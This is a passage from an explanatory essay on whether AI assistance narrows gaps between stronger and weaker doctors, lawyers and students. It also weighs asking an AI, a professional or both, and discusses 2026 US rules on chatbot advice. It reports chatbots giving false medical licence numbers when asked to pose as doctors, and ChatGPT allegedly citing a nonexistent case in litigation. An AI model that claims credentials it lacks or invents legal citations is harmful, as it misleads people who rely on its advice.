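Researchers can also check whether the standard deviation of scores is smaller when professionals use AI. Regression to the mean doesn't distort this check, because luck affects both sets of scores, but the check requires many participants. With 30 people in each group, the standard deviation would have to fall by about 30% before chance became an unlikely explanation.

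### Radiologists

The best test so far uses data from an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI that gave the probability of each of 15 findings. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues analysed 140 of these radiologists. When they measured skill and improvement on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit far more, improving by about 0.36 points more for each extra point of error without AI. When they used separate cases, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. Radiologists who were better without AI were generally still better with it. Years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools didn't predict who would benefit either.

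Martin (2026) revisited the same experiment in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, using all 227 radiologists, and found slightly stronger signs of narrowing. Average accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists one standard deviation less accurate than average gained about 0.34 percentage points more than the average radiologist, but this difference was just short of statistical significance. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the extra gain was 0.69 points and was significant. So a less accurate radiologist who knows how often they are wrong seems to make better use of AI than an overconfident one.

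The smaller figure matters more to patients, because they get a radiologist's accuracy together with any overconfidence. By that figure, the weaker of two radiologists who are two standard deviations apart would catch up by only about 0.7 points.

That AI is now several years old, but reviews published in 2026 don't show that AI generally narrows the differences between professionals in medical imaging either. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which covers a type of three-dimensional breast scan, found no significant improvement from AI assistance among junior or senior radiologists. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, junior doctors using AI were still less accurate than senior doctors using it, after adjustment for the type of scan, though the gap could be smaller than it was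 without AI.

### Clinics in Nairobi

LLMs can help with a whole consultation, and the largest tests of this come from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It checks the officer's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but doesn't have to follow it.

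*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. These figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, and the reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa under 0.3).

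The study also tracked how often each officer left a red alert unresolved. For officers at the 10th percentile, who left the fewest, the share of visits with an unresolved alert fell from 20% to zero. Officers in the middle also improved considerably. But those at the 90th percentile, who left the most, got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had stopped engaging with the tool. This looks more like the last row of the invented table than a narrowing. An unresolved alert partly measures whether someone uses the tool, but it is also related to the quality of care. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert and 34% of those that ended with a green one.

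In a later randomised trial, run between April and July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and analysed 9,347 of the officers' patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. However, the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the trial found about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

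Expert reviewers did rate the AI group's notes more highly, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Better plans may not have changed the outcomes much because nearly all of these patients recovered anyway. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. One such case, however important to the family, hardly affects an average over thousands of patients, most of whom had minor illnesses. The trial's main results are also averages across officers, so they can't show whether the weaker ones gained more.

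### Medical students

AI made a much larger difference to students diagnosing diseases they barely knew. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues gave 68 German students three written cases in early 2025. All could use websites and books, and a randomly chosen half could then also use GPT-4o, with a standard prompt and the complete case. The lupus figures below are calculated from the totals.

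| Correct main diagnosis | With GPT-4o | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels | 85% | 0% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 53% | 56% |
| Lupus | 94% | 41% |
| All three | 77.5% | 32.4% |

The students' scores were also closer together with GPT-4o. On a scale that gave credit for plausible diagnoses, the standard deviation was 28% lower than without it (2.3 against 3.2). With 34 students in each group, chance would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time. The result fits the idea that AI brings people up to a similar level when it can supply a lot of knowledge they lack. But three typical cases from one field can't show that it would do the same for practising rheumatologists, who already recognise these diseases.

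Students with GPT-4o also did better than the model alone, which was right 71.6% of the time. That lead came entirely from the arthritis case, where the model was usually wrong. On the other two cases, the model was right 67 times out of 68, while the students who used it were right only 61 times.

### Law students

Trials in law have used students rather than practising lawyers. The earliest, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), found that the effect of GPT-4 on exam results depended heavily on a student's starting level. According to Duncan's *High-flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI*, weaker students scored 45% higher with it and the best scored 20% lower. The 48 students sat one exam without AI and then another with it. Unless the calculation allowed for luck, part of this pattern would have appeared even if GPT-4 had no effect, because students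 who were unlucky or lucky in the first exam would tend to score closer to the average in the second.

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) designed a better test. In the summer of 2023, 59 students each did two legal tasks with GPT-4 and two without it. Each slope in the table relates students' grades on one unassisted task to their grades on the task in that row. A slope of 0.66 means that students one grade point apart on the first task were, on average, 0.66 points apart on the second. Luck on the first task lowers the slope whether or not students then use AI, so comparing the slopes with and without AI should remove the effect of regression to the mean.

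| Task | Standard deviation of grades, without and with GPT-4 | Slope, without and with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a complaint | 0.59, 0.50 | 0.66, 0.16 |
| Drafting a contract | 0.56, 0.40 | 0.56, 0.19 |
| Writing part of an employee handbook | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.01, 0.06 |
| Writing a memo to a client | 0.69, 0.76 | 0.29, 0.25 |

The slopes fell sharply on the two drafting tasks, where GPT-4 also helped most on average. Choi and colleagues conclude that when GPT-4 helps, it helps the weakest performers most. GPT-4 helped little with the client memo, the task closest to giving advice.

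Even the drafting result is less certain than it looks. The students who drafted with GPT-4 had done the handbook and memo unaided, so the study used those grades to predict their drafting grades. The other students had done both drafting tasks unaided, so the study used one drafting grade to predict the other. Memo grades didn't predict handbook grades even without AI, which suggests that they are poor predictors in general. That could explain some of the flatter slopes. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume every task predicts the others equally well. The standard deviations don't depend on this assumption, but with about 30 students in each group, neither fall in standard deviation is large enough to rule out chance.

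Later tools raised the average quality of work more. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2024 versions of OpenAI's o1-preview and Vincent AI, a legal research product. The 127 students did better work on four of six assignments with either tool (LawNext, *Another New Study of Legal AI*, 2025). An average gain is good for clients, but weak and strong students could have improved equally, which would leave the gap between them unchanged.

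A 2026 trial by Nicholas Bednar and colleagues used a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025. About 100 students wrote a legal memo without AI and then had 20 minutes to revise it with Gemini. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, weaker drafts often improved, while stronger ones sometimes got worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* adds that the students' overall ranking didn't change, although their work became more similar in quality. Everyone revised with AI, so the trial can't show how much the weaker drafts would have improved with 20 minutes of revision without it. If the pattern is real, it resembles the third row of the invented table, in which the gap narrows partly because the best get worse, so the tenant wouldn't benefit from that if his lawyer were one of the good ones.

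### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice

In Nairobi, officers often ignored good advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered 918 safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and only 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed 195 alerts fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The experts thought the officers' choice was unjustified in 716 cases. Some officers may have had reasons that the notes don't show, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test, but such reasons are unlikely to explain most of the 716.

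Professionals may come to accept more of an AI's advice as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists after their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some radiologists still rejected half of its findings, while others accepted nearly all of them, so two patients at the same hospital, with the same scan and the same AI, could get different diagnoses depending on which radiologist read the scan. These figures don't show which radiologists used the AI well, because a rejection can be correct and deaths among patients didn't change.

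Wrong advice can also lead people to abandon a correct answer. The arthritis case in the German trial concerned a 20-year-old woman, and GPT-4o usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that by definition begins before the age of 16. The number of students with the correct diagnosis fell from 25 of 34 before using the model to 18 afterwards. Two students asked the model about the age limit and kept their correct answer.

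Across all three cases, Roemer and colleagues counted 8 harmful acceptances out of 29 wrong suggestions (28%) and 8 harmful rejections out of 73 correct ones (11%). The first figure may be too low, because 13 students gave the juvenile diagnosis after using the model, compared with one before.

AI errors can mislead experienced radiologists too. Yu and colleagues measured errors on a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI's predicted probability was within 20 points of the experts' answer, it reduced radiologists' average error by 0.7 points. When the prediction was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by 17 points. The data contained only 371 of these bad predictions, compared with more than 176,000 good ones, but the radiologists couldn't reliably recognise the bad ones.

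AI can also make a professional's confidence a less reliable sign of accuracy. Among the German students without GPT-4o, those who were more confident were more often right. Those who had used it were more confident on average, but their confidence had no clear link with accuracy. If doctors respond the same way, the woman would learn less from how sure her doctor sounds.

### Whether skills fade

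A professional who relies on AI for years might become worse at working without it, or never learn the skill. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern and cite a 2025 observational study on the risk that endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, lose skill after using AI. It is hard to separate a loss of skill from a change in patients or workload in an observational study.

Over shorter periods, the trials have instead found that professionals learn from using AI. At Penda, the share of visits in which the AI's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, but stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Officers seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the AI pointed them out, although some may only have learned to write notes that didn't trigger a red signal.

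The law trial tested this more directly. Before writing their memos, half of the students used Gemini to summarise an unfamiliar area of law, and their summaries were 50% to 70% better than those of the others. Both groups then applied that law to a client's problem without AI. Students who had used Gemini earlier still did better, and they understood the law no worse, contrary to what Bednar and colleagues had predicted. This may be because they could consult their better summaries while writing. The experiment took only a few hours, so it could not show whether using AI for longer would make trained lawyers worse at reading cases or keep new lawyers from learning how.

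## Choosing between AI, a professional and both

Doctors and lawyers differ a lot, and good ones are hard to pick out, but the differences alone don't mean everyone should ask an AI instead. If a patient gets a doctor at random and only wants to keep the average harm low, what matters is how the AI compares with the average doctor. The patient faces the same 15% risk of a wrong answer whether every doctor is wrong 15% of the time, or half are never wrong and the other half are wrong 30% of the time.

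### A worked comparison

As a made-up example, suppose doctors' error rates are spread evenly from 5% to 25%, and a particular person who consults an AI ends up with the wrong answer 12% of the time. This 12% includes both the person's mistakes and the model's.

| The person's alternative to the AI | Error rate | Compared with the AI's 12% |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor from the best quarter | 7.5% | Doctor better by 4.5 points |
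| The better of two random doctors | 11.7% | About the same |
| A random doctor | 15% | AI better by 3 points |
| A doctor from the worst quarter | 22.5% | AI better by 10.5 points |

The AI also does better than 65% of the doctors. That alone isn't a strong argument for using it, because an AI can beat most doctors and still be wrong more often than a doctor picked at random. If six doctors in ten were wrong 13% of the time and the other four 5%, a doctor picked at random would be wrong 9.8% of the time. An AI with an error rate between 9.8% and 13% would do better than six of the ten doctors but worse than a random pick.

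Variation among professionals matters to people who can choose well. Someone who could always pick the better of two doctors would do about as well as with the AI. But comparing death rates identifies the better of two hospital doctors only about 61% of the time. A patient who chose correctly that often would have about a 14% risk of a wrong answer, which is still higher than with the AI.

The variation among professionals also matters to people who are left with the weakest ones, because the AI would nearly halve the errors in the advice they get. The argument may be most useful for these people, but there is little direct evidence about who they are.

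Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. The AI's lead over a random doctor disappears if its mistakes are 25% more harmful on average, since 12% × 1.25 is 15%. If a doctor wrongly suspects heart disease in the woman with tightness in her chest, she has a few tests, but she could die if an AI wrongly reassures her.

The 12% error rate with AI also applies to just one person. Describing symptoms carefully might lower it to 8%. It might rise to 20% for someone who mentions only half of their symptoms, and three-quarters of the doctors would do better than AI for that person.

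### Asking both

The woman could also ask both the AI and an average doctor. Suppose her question is yes-or-no, such as whether she needs to be seen today. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 15% × 12%, or 1.8%, of cases. If they tend to make the same mistakes, both might be wrong in 6%.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 74.8% | 79% |
| Only the AI right | 13.2% | 9% |
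| Only the doctor right | 10.2% | 6% |
| Both wrong | 1.8% | 6% |

When the AI and the professional agree, the chance that they are wrong is 2.3% if their mistakes are independent and 7.1% if they share blind spots. Agreement is reassuring in both cases, but much less so in the second.

When the AI and the doctor disagree, she knows that one of them is wrong but not which. The AI is right in 56% of disagreements if their mistakes are independent and 60% if they are shared, so siding with it is only slightly better than tossing a coin. The odds also depend on how good the doctor is, which she can't tell. With independent mistakes, a doctor from the best quarter would be right in 63% of disagreements, while the AI would be right in 68% of disagreements with a doctor from the worst quarter.

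If she always sided with the AI, she would be wrong 12% of the time, the same as if she had never seen the doctor. If a second doctor settled every disagreement and was wrong 15% of the time, her overall risk of being wrong would fall to about 5% with independent mistakes and 8% with shared ones. But disputed cases are probably harder than most. If the second doctor were wrong in 30% of them, her risk would be about 9% with independent mistakes and 10.5% with shared ones.

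When AI and a professional disagree, a person can sometimes take the safer option without knowing who is right. If a doctor tells a patient to come back in a month and the AI tells her to go today, a heart tracing that afternoon is a minor inconvenience compared with a missed heart attack. If a chatbot gives a tenant a Friday deadline and a legal aid volunteer gives him until the following week, he can file by Friday. This doesn't work when both options carry serious risks, as with an operation or a settlement offer.

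### How often AI and doctors make the same mistakes

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, which set the answers of five LLMs from GPT-4's generation on 2,133 written cases against more than 40,000 responses from doctors. Individual doctors failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models in 34% to 54%. When a model missed the diagnosis, a doctor listed it 30% to 38% of the time.

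These figures imply that the best model and a doctor both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their mistakes had been independent. The correlation between their mistakes is therefore about 0.3, where 0 means the mistakes are unrelated and 1 means the two are always wrong on the same cases. With the same correlation, the AI and the doctor in the worked example would both be wrong about 5% of the time. The 6% is therefore a reasonable guess, but still only a guess, because the models are old and editors chose the cases partly for their educational value.

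Newer models also seem to make some of the same mistakes as doctors. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested five AI systems and eight doctors on 150 invented Polish consultations. The systems were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and Doctorina, which is made by the company behind the study. All five systems got the main diagnosis wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those, every doctor who saw the case got it wrong too. The doctors were wrong 43% of the time overall, so if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, we would expect them to miss at most three or four of the eight. However, eight cases are very few, and some of the expected answers may have been debatable.

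A second AI model is easier to consult than a doctor but may be a weaker check. Zöller and colleagues found that models agreed with one another more than with doctors, especially when both answers were wrong. A second model can still help. At least one of the four other models was right in 19 of the 27 cases that Doctorina got wrong, although a patient would have had to work out which one.

An AI's opinion can also be less independent once it has seen the doctor's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 American doctors that used a version of GPT-4 instructed to form its own view before considering the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, it listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't. The woman should therefore ask the AI about her symptoms before telling it what her doctor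 thinks.

Doctors can be swayed too. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a trial in which incorrect AI advice lowered doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, despite their 20 hours of training in using AI. It would be better for the woman to describe her symptoms first and mention the AI's diagnosis after the doctor has given one. Mentioning it then could help, because in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists who saw an AI's suggestions after making their own diagnosis corrected 35% to 47% of their mistakes, though they sometimes gave up a correct answer.

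If a patient's doctor has already consulted an AI, the doctor's agreement with the patient's own chatbot is weaker evidence that the advice is right. Telling the chatbot to argue the opposite probably won't make its advice independent of the doctor's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and models' forecasting errors tended to go in the same direction, and that instructions to reason differently rarely changed that.

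Hospitals could use their own cases to measure how often a doctor and an AI are both wrong, but they would need many cases. Amoei and colleagues, who propose such audits, give an invented example in which the doctor is wrong 9.5% of the time and the AI 7.5%. They suggest rejecting an AI if it and the doctor are both wrong more than 1.2 times as often as chance would predict. Even if the doctor's and the AI's mistakes were independent, the pair would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Amoei and colleagues knew of no hospital that had published such an audit. There seems to be no comparable evidence on lawyers.

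### What accuracy leaves out

A correct answer is only part of what a professional provides. An AI can tell the woman that she needs a heart tracing and a blood test, but someone has to do them. A doctor who listens to her chest may hear a murmur that she couldn't have described. If she needs medicine, someone with a licence will usually have to prescribe it. The tenant may need a lawyer to negotiate with the landlord's lawyer in the corridor and then speak for him in court, but a chatbot can only help him prepare to do both himself.

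Doctors and lawyers have a professional duty to keep what they hear confidential. A chatbot company's obligations depend mostly on its own terms and on general privacy law. Legal privilege also normally lets clients keep their discussions with a lawyer out of court, but conversations with a chatbot don't generally have that protection. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that privilege did not cover a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude. Other rules can protect material that people prepare for a lawsuit, so someone representing themselves may have more protection.

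Using a chatbot to check a lawyer's advice is risky because showing privileged letters to an outsider can forfeit the privilege. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* describes how Graciela Dela Torre, unhappy with her lawyers, uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether they were gaslighting her. The tenant can safely ask how an eviction hearing works, but he should be cautious about typing in an admission that his landlord's lawyer could use against him.

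### How often people get compensation

Another advantage of a professional is that a client can sue over negligent advice, though few injured patients do. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) matched New York hospital records from 1984 with malpractice claims. Of 280 patients injured by negligent care, eight filed a claim. Weighted to represent the whole state, the rate was 1.5%, with a plausible range from zero to 3.2%.

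Filing a claim doesn't guarantee payment either. California Healthline's *About 40% of Malpractice Claims Groundless* summarises a later study of 1,452 American claims, in which 73% of patients injured by a medical error received a payment. Multiplying the two figures suggests that only about 1.1% of negligently injured patients were compensated. Even if every payment covered the full loss, patients who each suffered $100,000 of harm would receive about $1,100 on average. These are rough estimates because the figures come from different samples and are decades old.

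Patients in England can also find it hard to get compensation when care harms them. According to the National Audit Office's *Costs of clinical negligence* (2025), the NHS settled 13,329 negligence claims in 2024–25, and 48% of them ended without damages. The vast majority of incidents that put patients' safety at risk never led to a claim. For claims settled for £25,000 or less, legal costs were 3.7 times the damages.

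Compensation for bad legal advice may be even harder to get. *When Lawyers Screw Up* (Levin, 2019) reviews a book on the subject by Herbert Kritzer and Neil Vidmar. At the time, only two American states, Oregon and Idaho, required lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, and in a Texas survey 63% of lawyers who practised alone had none. Specialists in suing other lawyers told Kritzer and Vidmar that they turned down cases below a minimum value, which was at least $100,000.

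Suppose the tenant's lawyer misses the deadline and the tenant loses a dispute over eight months' rent. His claim against the lawyer would be far too small for such a specialist to take. He would also have to prove that he would have won the eviction case if the lawyer had filed on time.

Clients who do claim against an insured lawyer usually get nothing. The Missouri Department of Commerce & Insurance's *Legal Malpractice Report* (2023) covers 1,377 claims closed over ten years, and 33% of them led to a payment, which averaged $164,478. Nobody knows how many clients had a good claim and never made one. In *Settlement Malpractice*, fewer than 1% of reported malpractice cases concerned a lawyer's handling of a settlement, although most civil lawsuits end in one. One possible explanation is that clients can't tell what a better lawyer would have got for them, which is at least as likely as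 lawyers being very good at settling cases.

The right to sue therefore offers little protection as insurance. It may work better as a deterrent, because a doctor or lawyer who gives terrible advice risks a lawsuit, higher premiums or the loss of a licence. No comparable figures exist for people who follow bad advice from an AI, and courts are only beginning to decide when the AI's maker is responsible.

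### The rules in late 2026

American states have long limited who may give professional advice. An unlicensed person can explain how evictions work but may be breaking the law by telling a tenant which defence to use. Legislators are now deciding how to apply that distinction to chatbots, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced this year.

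The narrowest rules concern chatbots that pretend to be professionals. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists limits on this among the common themes of new laws on companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and company. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and those of nine other states take effect in 2027. Therapy has stricter rules. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

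A New York bill, S7263, would go much further. It would bar companies from letting a chatbot give "substantive" advice that only a licensed person could lawfully give (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). Users could sue the company that runs the chatbot, but not a developer that merely licensed the underlying technology to it. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed the bill as in committee in spring 2026. The law firm Dechert notes that a similar bill in Virginia failed to get out of committee and one in New Hampshire would not let users sue.

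AI companies' terms can be stricter than the law. AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation* quotes an OpenAI policy against using its services for legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional." OpenAI also offers ChatGPT Health to the public, so the policy is a poor guide to how people use its products. The policy may matter more in deciding who is to blame when something goes wrong.

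In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a role-playing site, over chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. The case is one of two lawsuits that could clarify the law. White then found chatbots on five other sites that gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked (*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, 2026). White had selected or created doctor characters for the test, so the results don't show how often ordinary users meet such claims.

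The other lawsuit grew out of Dela Torre's case. She had settled a dispute with the insurer Nippon Life, and her lawyer told her the settlement was final. According to Nippon, she then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to try to reopen the case. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* reports that after a judge refused, she started a second lawsuit, in which she filed 44 motions and other requests and cited a case that Nippon says doesn't exist. In March 2026 Nippon sued OpenAI for $10.3 million, accusing it of practising law without a licence. It also wants a court order to stop OpenAI from giving legal assistance in Illinois.

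Some regulators are instead allowing AI services to do specific tasks. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small unpaid debts. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which Doctronic's AI system renews some prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Both tasks are narrow and repetitive, which makes mistakes easier to find than in open-ended advice.

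### Whether to restrict AI advice

The best argument for restricting advice is that people can't judge the advice they get. If a company doesn't lose customers when it gives bad advice, it needs another reason to improve. In the laboratory market that Dulleck and colleagues studied, liability improved sellers' behaviour far more than reputation did. The case is stronger for AI because one fault can affect millions of people and bad legal advice also harms courts and opponents.

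Better accuracy wouldn't satisfy every critic. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that ChatGPT's design is at fault in the Nippon case because nothing in it makes ChatGPT stop giving information and refuse to act as a lawyer. If Nippon's account is right, Dela Torre already had correct advice from a lawyer and abandoned it.

The best argument for permitting AI advice is that a ban wouldn't provide a lawyer for anyone who now goes without one. Under a rule like New York's, a chatbot might refuse to help a tenant answer a lawsuit, while the landlord's lawyer could still use AI to prepare it. A company that had to pay for bad answers would also have a reason to refuse difficult questions, even if it could answer most of them well.

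Which argument is stronger depends largely on what people would do without AI. Suppose that people with no adviser are wrong 40% of the time and that AI lowers this to 12%, a gain of 28 points. Switching from a doctor in the best quarter to AI raises the error rate by 4.5 points. A ban would then prevent more mistakes than it caused only if at least seven people had left such doctors for every person who had no adviser. But if a good website could lower the error rate of people with no adviser to 15%, AI would improve on that by only three points, and a ban would prevent more mistakes than it caused even if the two groups were the same size. The second case is plausible, since people in the Oxford trial did at least as well with search engines as with the models of 2024.

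A ban on false claims to a licence is much easier to defend, because honest users lose almost nothing by it. Kristen Gonzalez, the New York bill's sponsor, cites such claims as her reason for acting. She told Reuters that no law stops a model from calling itself a lawyer and then giving legal advice (remarks reproduced in Law Commentary's *New York Senate Bill Would Bar AI Chatbots*). Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) agrees that impersonation is a problem, but objects that the bill covers far more than that and leaves courts to guess what separates information from advice.

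The effect of liability on AI advice depends on which errors it covers. If a company had to pay when its chatbot told someone with obvious signs of a heart attack to stay at home, it would have a strong reason to fix the fault and little reason to stop explaining how to answer an eviction notice. A broader rule could discourage such explanations. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* concerns a proposal for strict liability, which generally makes a company pay for a defective product even if it was careful. If courts treated every wrong answer as a defect, the cheapest way for a company to avoid paying would be to have its chatbot refer the tenant to a lawyer instead of explaining the notice.
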